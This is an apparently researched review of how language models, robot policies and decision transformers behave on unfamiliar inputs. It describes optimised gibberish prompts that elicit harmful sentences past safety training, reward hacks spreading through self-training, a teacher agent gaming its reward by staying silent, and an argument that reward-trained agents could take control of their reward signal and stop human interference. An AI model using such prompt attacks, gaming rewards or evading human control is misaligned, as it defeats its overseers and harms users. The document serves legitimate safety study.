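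Both models' developers had trained them to avoid harmful text, yet harmful sentences were the easiest to elicit from all four versions. Cherepanova and Zou say this suggests a "lack of alignment" on prompts far from ordinary language. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because success was generally higher for the kinds of text the models could predict better, and harmful sentences were among the most predictable. Safety training might have made them harder to elicit than before, but still no harder than a news headline. Testing the same models before safety training would have helped settle this.

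Another of their experiments did include such a baseline. Of 60 facts about the Harry Potter books, they elicited 66% from LLaMA2 7B and 36% from a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. Training against some content can therefore carry over to gibberish prompts, but only partly. Reciting a harmful sentence is a much smaller failure than giving someone working instructions, and these are small models from 2023.

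Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the strings that had worked, and deleting the punctuation broke 97%. An observer who knows what one string does can therefore infer little about what a string that differs by a single token will do.

Nobody has fully explained why the strings work. The chatbots assigned them about the same probability as random strings of the same length, but the strings were slightly more ordered and often contained a relevant fragment, such as "wiki" when the target came from Wikipedia. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that such prompts consist mostly of punctuation and of nouns that are rarer in the training data, which suggests they may be related to glitch tokens. The researchers could also distinguish these prompts from natural language using a small part of the network's internal activity.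 *Unnatural language processing* (2023) also reports deep differences in how models process the two, and suggests that models have by chance developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. The effect also occurs outside attacks, since *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that many ordinary prompts have unreadable counterparts.

### Typical cases and worst cases

Cherepanova and Zou mention that their chatbots typically respond to a random string by saying that the question makes no sense. When given gibberish found by search, the same models produced a sentence the researchers had chosen.

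These results answer different questions. Let b(x) be the probability that a model behaves badly on input x, and P(x) the probability that a tester draws x. Random testing estimates

Σ_x P(x) · b(x),

the average over the inputs that the tester draws. A search tries to find

max_x b(x),

the worst behaviour on any allowed input. The average can be close to zero while the maximum is close to one.

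For OLMo, Land and Bartolo also ran their test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 failures. The 993 tokens that their ranking picked out contained 175 of these, while a random sample of the same size would have contained about four. The random sample would correctly show that more than 99% of tokens pass, even though the search found 175 that don't. Neither result can replace the other, because 175 out of 993 doesn't measure how often users will encounter a bad token.

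Sampling has no realistic chance of finding the exceptions among longer strings. LLaMA2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, the length Cherepanova and Zou used. Even a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the model is safe, since a better search may succeed.

Marks's evidence has the same limitation. He observed that GPT-3 usually gave ordinary-looking answers to gibberish. That was a fair summary of its typical behaviour, but it could not have revealed exceptions, such as an instruction-trained GPT-3 telling people that they were bananas.

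### Whether anyone meets these strings by accident

Optimised gibberish is very unlikely to reach a model by accident, because only a few strings out of 10⁹⁰ work and a near miss usually fails. But a person who wants the model to misbehave can search for a working string, and an agent that reads web pages or files takes in text that strangers wrote.

The reply is weaker for single tokens, because a glitch token need only occur once. Tang and colleagues point out that such strings can turn up in product names, database fields and code. They tested five models on tasks such as copying text exactly and completing a name in a program, with inputs containing glitch tokens. Average accuracy was 45%, and it rose to 68% when they replaced those tokens with ordinary ones.

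Some inputs that draw strange responses contain no rare tokens. In July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5 responded strangely to short messages containing a row of dashes, which many people use as a divider. The Austin's Nerdy Things blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* reports more than 1,300 tests of such inputs. Three hyphens alone often led the model to write a whole essay or short story, while two hyphens did not. Responses to ten identical requests ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens. The subjects varied less, and in one batch nine of the 27 documents with titles were about maps.

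The model seems to have treated the hyphens as part of an unfinished document and continued it. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post about a similar prompt, gives the same explanation, though several readers could not reproduce the effect. If this explanation is right, the text imitation learned in pretraining can still surface after post-training has turned the model into an assistant.

A one-line system prompt telling the model that it was chatting with a user stopped the behaviour in all 24 trials. With only "You are a helpful assistant", the model still wrote a document in 9 of 12 trials. Most chatbot users would never have seen these stories, because chatbot developers supply a fuller prompt. But the model also continued a file header that broke off partway, so a program that sent it a truncated file without such a prompt could have triggered the behaviour by accident.

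## Imitation-trained robots given meaningless instructions

Marks's suggestion was about agents, which take actions, so the most direct test is to give a meaningless instruction to a robot trained to imitate demonstrations. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulation. The robots hardly ever stayed still, and many smoothly carried out a task nobody had requested.

### Why the recordings never show a robot waiting

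These robots run on *vision-language-action policies* (VLAs), which are neural networks that take in camera images, a written instruction, and usually the position of the robot's arm. The network outputs a short run of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then the network produces the next one using new camera images. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned from pictures and text, then train it on recordings of a robot arm doing tasks, typically steered by a person. Many VLAs generate a chunk from random noise, much as a diffusion model generates a picture, so the same image and instruction can lead to different movements.

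As Jang and colleagues point out, each recording begins with an instruction and ends when the robot finishes the task, so waiting is never the right response. People do pause while steering a robot arm, but developers often delete the pauses. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a widely used open policy, reports that the policy copied the pauses when they were left in and could freeze permanently partway through a task. The policy in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) got stuck in the same way, and deleting about a third of the recorded actions largely fixed the problem. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) also drops frames in which the arm moves a millimetre or less and barely turns.

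Imitation can therefore teach a robot to stay still, but developers removed pauses from the training data because pausing got in the way of finishing tasks. Every remaining example shows movement, so without a usable instruction, a network's most likely output is also movement.

### Two hundred starts in one kitchen

Jang and colleagues tested six *checkpoints*, or saved versions of trained policies, on LIBERO-Goal, one of several standard task sets in the robot-arm simulator LIBERO. Its ten tasks share one kitchen. The tasks are to open a drawer, turn on the stove, push a plate, or put a bowl, a wine bottle or cream cheese in various places. Two of the checkpoints were versions of GR00T N1.7, a policy from NVIDIA. NVIDIA released one for this kitchen, and the researchers trained the other themselves.

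They prepared 200 starting states with the objects in slightly different positions, and ran each main instruction from all of them with the same random seeds. Any difference in the robot's behavior between two instructions therefore came from the wording. Each episode lasted up to 300 steps, and after each step a program checked whether the robot had completed any of the ten tasks. The robot counted as staying still only if it completed no task, touched nothing and kept the end of its arm within 5 cm of where it started.

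The robots moved in all 3,600 episodes where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". The table shows how often each checkpoint completed the requested task when given a proper instruction, and how often it completed any task when given one of these three.

| Checkpoint | Proper instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
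| GR00T, retrained | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T, official | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, completed a task almost as often with no instruction as with a proper one. It competently did something nobody had requested, whereas Marks expected an agent in an unfamiliar situation to be incompetent.

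SmolVLA rarely completed anything, but it was no more cautious than the other policies. With an empty instruction, it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, but its arm still moved at least 5 cm in all of them and typically about 40 cm. SmolVLA was also the weakest policy with proper instructions, so its few completions may only reflect a general difficulty in finishing tasks.

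LIBERO's usual scoring would have hidden most of this, because it records only whether the robot completed the one task assigned to each starting state. With an empty instruction, the retrained GR00T completed some task in 63% of episodes but scored only 6.5% by that measure, which would suggest that it did very little.

Impossible requests had much the same effect as meaningless ones. Neither of the two GR00T checkpoints stayed still in any of 400 episodes when given sentences such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The retrained checkpoint completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 61% of episodes, and the official one did so in 73%. When the sentence named something that wasn't there, such as a refrigerator, the retrained checkpoint completed a task in 63.5% of episodes.

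Yet both checkpoints followed valid instructions well. When the researchers gave them the instruction for a different task from the one assigned to the starting state, they completed the new task in 92% and 96% of episodes. Changing the instruction could therefore change which task the robot did, although no instruction in these tests made it do nothing.

### How much an observer could have predicted

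A forecast that the robot would move would have been right every time. A checkpoint's results on an empty instruction also roughly predicted how often it would complete a task when told "xxx" or "do something". Out of 200 episodes, the number it completed with either of those inputs was always within 23 of the number it completed with the empty instruction.

Most checkpoints also tended to do one particular task. The official GR00T put the bowl on the cabinet in 45, 43 and 46 episodes with the three inputs. The retrained GR00T most often put the wine bottle on the rack and turned on the stove almost as often, while π0.5, Fast-WAM and Evo-1 mostly put the bowl on the plate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) had already reported similar behaviour in the same kitchen, where a policy called OpenVLA-OFT turned on the stove or put the bowl on it when given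 gibberish.

Each checkpoint's most common behaviour was the same for all three inputs, as Jang and colleagues conclude, with one narrow exception. Given "do something", Evo-1 put the bowl on the stove 42 times and on the plate 41 times. How often a checkpoint produced a given behaviour varied more across inputs. For example, π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 episodes with an empty instruction but only 70 with "xxx".

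The favourites would have been harder to predict before any runs. Three policies may have favoured the plate because of how often each task occurs in the training data. As far as their documentation shows, all three learned from four LIBERO task sets together, and in one of those sets every task ends with a bowl on a plate. Frequency doesn't explain the favourites of the retrained GR00T, which learned the kitchen's tasks from exactly 20 recordings of each. If it had chosen tasks in proportion to their frequency, it would have picked each about 10% of the time, but it moved the bottle to the rack in 26% of episodes and turned on the stove in 22.5%.

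Single episodes were even less predictable. When the researchers repeated GR00T runs with different random seeds, the same starting state led to the same outcome in only 47% to 65% of cases. The starting state has some influence, because outcomes drawn at random from the overall frequencies would match only about 27% of the time for the retrained version and 38% for the official one. An observer could have predicted that the retrained version, given an empty instruction, would put the bottle on the rack, turn on the stove or complete no task, and would have been right about 85% of the time. That forecast is useful, but the observer still wouldn't know whether the stove would be on. The researchers did not measure whether any of these outcomes would have caused harm.

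### Attempts to keep the robot still

The simplest safeguard is a switch that blocks all movement unless a command has arrived. Jang and colleagues calculated from their recorded episodes that such a switch would have prevented every task the robots completed with an empty instruction. But "xxx" counts as a command, so π0.5 would still have completed 173 unrequested tasks in 200 episodes. They then tested three other methods.

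One attempted fix was to begin every instruction with the words "if no task is given do not move". None of the six checkpoints stayed still. Three completed more unrequested tasks than before, and SmolVLA's success with proper instructions fell from 75.5% to 1%. The added words mostly changed which task the robot did, much as a request would. The policies had learned from recordings in which every sentence was a request, so this isn't surprising.

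Another method was a gate outside the policy. At the start of an episode, a program asks the policy for two action chunks from the same camera image and the same random noise, one with the given instruction and one with an empty instruction. It measures the distance d between the two chunks and holds the arm still for the whole episode if

d(chunk with the instruction, chunk with no instruction) ≤ τ.

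To set the threshold τ, the researchers gave each policy the same instruction repeatedly with different noise and took the 95th percentile of the resulting distances. A distance above τ suggests that the instruction changed the plan. For the retrained GR00T, τ was 1.18. The typical distance was 0.18 for "xxx" and 2.67 for a proper instruction, so the two were easy to separate.

The gate kept five of the checkpoints still in at least 96% of episodes without a task, and wrongly blocked at most 5% of proper instructions. It worked badly on π0.5, where it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of proper instructions, cutting the policy's success from 96% to 73.5%. The wrongly blocked instructions were mostly for three tasks, including the one π0.5 most often performed without a meaningful instruction. If a robot already puts the bowl on the plate without being asked, it will start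 moving in much the same way when asked to do so, and a gate that compares the two plans can't tell them apart.

The gate's decision also has to come at the very start, because the instruction mainly affects the early movements. After that, the robot mostly continues what it has begun. On the first camera image, only 11% of the distances between chunks for different proper instructions fell below τ. By step 75, when the arm had usually touched something, 95% did.

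The remaining method was to supply the missing training examples. The researchers retrained GR00T, replacing the instruction in about 15% of the training samples with an empty string, a sentence unrelated to any task, or random letters. The correct action in these samples was to hold still. They trained three checkpoints this way, each with a different seed. In 1,800 episodes with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", none of the checkpoints completed a task, and they touched nothing in at least 98% of episodes. Success with proper instructions remained above 90%.

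Staying in place was harder. Depending on the input, one checkpoint held still in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, another in 25% to 81%, and the third in 1% to 57%. In most of the other episodes, the policy kept making tiny movements that added up to more than 5 cm over 300 steps. The three checkpoints differed only in their training seed, so nobody could have predicted from the training recipe which one would drift.

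None of the three held still when an instruction named an absent object. They completed some other task in 66% to 70% of those episodes, no less often than GR00T without this training. The added examples had taught the policy to recognise inputs that don't look like requests, but no training example required it to check whether it could carry out a request, so it hadn't learned to do that. The language model that Kang and colleagues trained to say "I don't know" had a similar limit, since it used the reply appropriately only when the training labels matched what it didn't know.

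### When the scene gives the task away

Some earlier experiments seemed to show that these robots ignore language entirely. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a task in which the robot puts salad dressing in a basket and replaced the instruction with "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm followed nearly the same path and still fetched the salad dressing. When they put a can of soup in the dressing's place, the robot took the soup, and when they removed the dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on air.

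Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, reached a similar conclusion by testing ten policies while changing seven aspects of LIBERO. Rewording the instruction was one of the less harmful changes, lowering success rates by about 25 percentage points on average. Changing the camera angle or the arm's starting position cut some policies' success rates from about 95% to below 10%. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one set of tasks when the instruction was deleted. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the robots still tended to fetch the original object.

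This is hard to square with a GR00T that follows a changed instruction 96% of the time, until one looks at the scenes. The salad dressing task belongs to LIBERO-Object, where each task has its own arrangement of objects. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe a policy's choice with Bayes' rule:

P(action | scene, instruction) ∝ P(action | scene) · P(instruction | scene, action).

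In the shared kitchen, the scene alone leaves all ten tasks about equally likely, so a policy needs the instruction to determine which one to do. In LIBERO-Object, each arrangement appears in training with only one task. The first factor is then close to 1 for the actions of that task, and a network can fit the recordings without using the instruction. When Fang and colleagues tested policies with no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.2% of the LIBERO-Object tasks and 10% of those in the shared kitchen.

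Xie and Alanwar tested this explanation by replacing the instruction with one for another task possible in the same scene and, separately, by making the instruction unreadable.

| Policy and scene | Completed the swapped-in task | Completed the intended task when the instruction was unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, shared kitchen | 97% | 10–13% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one task per layout | 0–1% | 97–100% |
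| π0.5, shared kitchen | 97% | 7–12% |
| π0.5, one task per layout | 28% | 62–72% |

A single version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all the scenes showed the same contrast, completing the swapped-in task 98% of the time in the shared kitchen and never in LIBERO-Object. The same policy can therefore follow or ignore instructions, depending on what the scene reveals about the task. π0.5 is a partial exception. When the layout and the instruction pointed to different tasks, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the one the layout suggested in 30% and neither in 42%.

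This explanation is incomplete. Xie and Alanwar retrained a policy on the shared kitchen with a coloured square in the corner of every image that identified the task, expecting it to rely on the square and stop using the instruction. When the two conflicted, it still followed the instruction 92% of the time, probably because the language model inside it already provided a way to fit the data. A policy can also ignore instructions when only language distinguishes the tasks. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a small trial on a real robot in which a policy trained on six such tasks in one shared scene made the same motion whatever the instruction was, and completed none of the tasks.

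Training on more tasks per scene helps, though not always by much. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) added recordings of new tasks in familiar layouts to the training data. Success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 90% when the training data included one such task, but only to 28% when it included many.

Policies can also differ sharply when otherwise valid instructions contain distracting content, which none of these tests covered. In *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA-OFT and another policy, AVA-VLA, lost nearly all their success with even the mildest distractions, while five others kept roughly 60% to 73% of theirs. Ordinary test scores did not predict this difference, since AVA-VLA and GR00T had both scored 95% without the distractions.

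### Reaching for where the object used to be

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies in LIBERO-Object by requesting a different object that was visible and within reach. The policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On real robots, π0.5 did so in about 81% of trials and GR00T in 94%. A robot that fetches the wrong object may have failed to register the new instruction, or registered it without acting on it.

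The researchers then trained simple classifiers to read the name of the requested object from the policies' internal signals, and these were almost always right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifiers read the part of the network that processes the instruction, and the instruction contains the object's name. But it does show that the name isn't lost there. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence, success in LIBERO-Object fell from about 98% or more to between 49% and 87%. Gibberish can therefore do more harm than the salad dressing example suggests, even when the scene makes the task clear.

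Jiang and colleagues did not establish why the name has so little influence on which object the robot picks up. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, made more progress by intervening inside the network. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of their six policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

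They then left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. Three policies still went to the location for the scene's usual task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 instead went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene. The instruction did affect the latter three, but they went to a remembered location where the object no longer was.

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the arm by two routes. The image-processing part of the network uses the instruction to mark where the named object is, and the part that generates movements also receives the instruction directly. By a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The two routes were directing the arm to different places. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place,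 the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict. Strengthening the image route and weakening the direct one raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

A moved object is a meaningful but new situation, the kind of input Marks was mostly worried about. Anyone who had the training recordings and knew which habit a policy had learned could predict the robots' behaviour here fairly well. The robots still failed at the task, and the failure looks much like an ordinary, deliberate reach until the gripper closes on the wrong thing.

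### One familiar kitchen

Jang and colleagues used a single simulated kitchen with no hazardous tasks, and they gave impossible requests or instructions for a different task only to the two GR00T checkpoints. Some of the related experiments used real robots, but in those the researchers changed the requested object and did not use meaningless strings.

The instruction was also the only unfamiliar thing in these tests. The robot started from a normal position in a familiar kitchen, which probably explains why its movements were so smooth. Given "xxx" in an unfamiliar kitchen, it might not carry out any task smoothly. Disturbances to the robot's movements are much more damaging. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to each movement of π0. Noise of 2.5% of the allowed range cut its success rate to 52%, and 5% cut it to zero, which they attribute to compounding error.

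The policies are small compared with current language models, and their final training was narrow. The retrained GR00T learned its kitchen tasks from just 200 recordings. Some developers now train on far more varied data before this final stage, such as the roughly 60,000 hours described in *From Foundation to Application* (2026). Zhang and colleagues found one sign that earlier training matters. π0 and π0.5 started from the same vision-language model and were last trained on the same LIBERO recordings, but only π0.5 could still locate a moved object from its name, and this difference predated the LIBERO training. Jang and colleagues tested only policies that had been through the final stage, so their results don't show whether a policy with broader training would also have a favourite task.

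## What changes when reward training is added to imitation

The robots that acted on "xxx" had learned only by copying demonstrations. Developers usually want an agent that does better than its demonstrator, so they commonly condition an imitator on a higher reward than anyone in its data earned, retrain it on the best of its own attempts, or train it for reward with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original. Each method makes the agent take some actions more often than the people in its data did. This is dangerous if people avoided those actions because they knew they were harmful, as with the vase.

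### Asking for more reward than the data contain

A decision transformer takes a target return as part of its input, so a target above every score in the recordings is out of distribution even when the game is familiar. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally start with a target above the theoretical maximum, to push the network towards its best play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that too low a target may make the agent copy mediocre runs, while too high a target may take it outside its data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training does not constrain what a policy does with a target far above the data.

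When Chen and colleagues varied the score they requested from a decision transformer, the score it earned followed closely. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raised the target score beyond the best recorded run in simulated walking tasks. They compared a decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network that uses only the current state and the average reward still wanted per step. The decision transformer's performance held steady. RvS's performance also held steady when the recordings were fairly good, but it fell sharply at high targets when most of them were poor. When asked for expert performance in a running task with mostly poor recordings, RvS scored −0.4 and the decision transformer scored 34.5, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

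Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer was stable because it could ignore the target. It receives the target and the state as separate tokens, and attention can give an unhelpful token little weight. When they merged the two tokens so that the network could not ignore the target, its performance fell quickly once the target left the range of the training data. The original network had stayed stable because an unfamiliar target hardly affected it, much as an unknown word in a longer prompt hardly affected Midjourney.

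Developers can also train this stability into a model. Nguyen and colleagues took the best recorded runs, relabelled them with targets above the data's maximum, and trained RvS to produce much the same actions. This training, combined with giving good runs more weight, raised RvS's average score over nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5. The policy learned to act like its best demonstrators when given targets that were too high.

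Other systems respond differently to high targets. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) found that a decision transformer trained on many games might target returns that never occur in its data. Choosing feasible targets instead raised its combined score from 1.35 to 1.73. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that targets above the data's range generally worked better for a return-conditioned model that predicts how a simulated robot's situation will develop. An observer who knew only that the target was too high could not have predicted whether performance would rise, hold or collapse. These experiments measured scores or prediction errors, so they don't show whether the agents did anything dangerous.

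Marks's expectation that imitators rarely invent new behaviour has some support. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes a test in which the decision transformer had trouble finding the best actions because the training data left them out. Methods that follow a learned estimate of each action's value could choose them. This limit makes an imitator less competent, but it should also make it less likely to find a harmful action that nobody recorded.

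High targets cause a different problem when scores depend on luck. Suppose the people in the recordings pressed two buttons equally often. One always gave 5 points, and the other gave 10 points half the time and took away 20 the other half. Every run that scored 10 came from the second button, so an agent asked for 10 always presses it and loses 5 points per press on average. An observer could predict this bad choice perfectly from the recordings. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling game in which return-conditioned agents fail even with unlimited data.

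Even a sensible target does little to keep the agent predictable on a long run, because the network's input includes its own recent actions. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) tracked a decision transformer through a simulated maze, using a separate network trained on the same recordings to predict what would happen next. The prediction errors rose above their usual range before the agent's performance fell, and they stayed there for long stretches.

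Gautam and colleagues then built an agent that proposes an action from each of several lengths of recent history. It discards any history whose recent prediction error is above the 95th percentile for held-out recordings, then picks the action with the highest estimated value from the rest. When they removed the error check and picked by value alone, the longest stretch of high error was about eight times as long. An observer can therefore use prediction error to detect when an agent is in unfamiliar situations. They don't claim a guarantee, because the agent's own actions affect which inputs it receives next.

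### How fast a reward hack spreads

Retraining an agent on its own best attempts changes its training data. Marks argued that a newly discovered hack would at first be unlikely under the model, so it might take many rounds of training to become common, which would give people time to step in.

In the comments on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that a single example could be enough for a model to adapt. A decision transformer learns how its environment works as well as how people act in it. A mouse that has learned the layout of a maze can change its route after finding food in a new place once, and Gwern expected a capable model to adapt as quickly.

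Marks answered with an example in which training should make hacking only slightly more likely. Suppose the agent has 10,000 stored episodes, one of them a hack, and aims for a score in the top 5%. Of the 500 episodes in that top 5%, 499 are ordinary, and a model that always hacked would predict those very badly.

Gwern objected that one outlier would change the model's estimate of what counts as a high score. Suppose scores have averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and then one hack earns 10,000. The model would learn that far higher scores are possible and aim for those, so its behaviour would "flip instantaneously".

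Gwern and Marks were describing different agents. Gwern's tries to reach the requested score and would use a hack if that made success more certain. Gwern also doubted that the agent kept a store of past episodes. Marks replied that an online decision transformer does keep one and learns to behave like the past episodes that earned the requested score. In Marks's version, a program calculates the target from the store, so the model's estimate of what counts as a high score doesn't matter.

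An idealised case shows what Marks's version implies. This is an illustration, and real training would be less tidy. Suppose the agent imitates the top 5% of its store exactly, hacks always outscore ordinary episodes, and each round of play replaces the whole store. If hacks make up a share h of the store, their share after the next round is

min(1, h / 0.05) = min(1, 20h).

If one episode in 10,000 is a hack, it makes up 0.01% of the store but 0.2% of the top 500, so the next 10,000 episodes contain about 20 hacks. Those 20 make up 4% of the new top 500, and the share keeps growing.

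Marks also suggested drawing a fixed share of the training episodes, such as half, from the original human data. If the share is half and the human episodes contain no hacks, the growth factor falls from 20 to 10, because only half the training episodes come from the agent.

| Rounds of replacement | Hacks in the store, no human data kept | Hacks in the store, half human data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
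| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |

When half the data is human, hacks can make up at most 50% of it, and at that point every episode the agent produces is a hack. The agent reaches that point in the fourth round with or without the human data. Human episodes would have to fill more than 95% of the store to stop the share of hacks from growing.

This supports Marks on the first step. One example does not make an agent that really imitates switch to hacking, and reviewers have about 20 hacks to find after the first round and 400 after the second. If they deleted more than 95% of the hacks before each round of training, the hack would eventually disappear. If half the training data came from humans, deleting more than 90% would be enough.

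Gwern's worry fits the later steps better. Over four rounds of selecting for reward, the hack spreads from one episode to all of them, and without human data a single round raises its share from 4% to 80%. The choice of target also matters. If the user asked for the highest score on record, an exact imitator would hack at once, because the only matching episode would be the hack.

The calculation also leaves out Gwern's point about generalisation, because it assumes exact imitation, in which the model learns only how often the hack occurs. A large network might connect the hack with other things it has learned, or learn about a hack from text without trying it. Gwern gives a harmless example, telling an agent about a hidden room in the Atari game *Adventure*, and a harmful one, telling it about a security flaw in real software.

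### What a KL penalty protects

Developers often make language-model assistants by training a text predictor for reward with a KL penalty. For a trained agent π and an imitator π₀, the divergence over whole courses of action τ is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_τ π(τ) · log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)).

Training an agent to always do something the imitator would do with probability p requires a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the imitator. If the imitator breaks the vase once in a million runs, this is 13.8 nats, so a limit of 20 nats allows the agent to break it every time. A limit of 10 nats does not, but it still allows the agent to break the vase in about three quarters of its runs. A finite limit rules out breaking the vase entirely only if the imitator would never break it, because the required divergence is then infinite.

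The protection therefore depends on the imitator ruling out what its demonstrators would never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a careful imitator can't do this in an unprecedented situation. Its ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator's behaviour. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of a program that expresses it, and the imitator updates the weights as demonstrations arrive.

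Suppose the recordings of a cook never include a power cut. Both "cook normally" and "cook normally until the first power cut, then do whatever earns the most reward" fit them. The longer rule starts with less weight because it takes more bits to write, but the recordings can't lower its weight relative to the shorter one, since both make the same predictions until the power fails. When the power fails, the imitator must still give the longer rule some probability, even though the cook would never follow it.

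The paper's Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let Δ be the number of extra bits needed to add "after E, pursue reward" to a program. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, the imitator also considers this altered version, with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight. After E, the imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy π gives it, so

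KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Δ bits.

The agent pays this once and can then pursue reward for the rest of its run. In the theorem, Δ is

K(U) + K(E) + K(v · π₀(h)) + d,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward function, v is any value below the best the agent could achieve, π₀(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The third term is hard to interpret, but the others can be small, since "add up the rewards" is a very short program. If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would cost at most 14 nats.

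The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

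This is dangerous only if training can find such a policy and near-maximal reward is itself harmful. Cohen and colleagues think the second condition is plausible for a very capable agent, because it could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. The theorem doesn't directly predict how any real model will behave, because no computer can run their ideal imitator, but it shows why normal-looking samples from GPT-3 are poor evidence about an agent with reward training. Sampling shows an imitator's typical behaviour and can miss the exceptions that reward training, like the search for optimised gibberish, selects for.

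### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with a version of Mixtral trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and an agent that started from Mixtral's predictions played a teacher. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do, but could not find a good setting. Either the agent learned nothing, or it found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered. They then capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

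With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student scored a neutral 0.5 and took up almost no space, so many could fit in one conversation. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several blank turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent used little more of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies. With 10 nats, it could not force the silence, but it used nearly its whole budget trying and had moderate success.

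With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can be trained to always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you," so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from Mixtral. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it usually picked the one from the less heavily trained teacher.

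| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, blank turns stayed about as common for the 10-nat agent and became more common for the 20-nat agent, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

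The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because the agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others, so the results describe what happens when reward training succeeds. They also say that the model and training were too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. In particular, they did not confirm that strategies tend to be simple because they maximise reward. Silence was simple and probably earned the most reward, but it was not simple for that reason.

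Someone who knew the theory could have forecast that the agent would settle on a simple, repetitive behaviour that scored well. They could have forecast silence only if they had also noticed that blank replies score 0.5 and take up no room. Nobody was harmed, but the agent was useless as a teacher despite being very good at earning reward.

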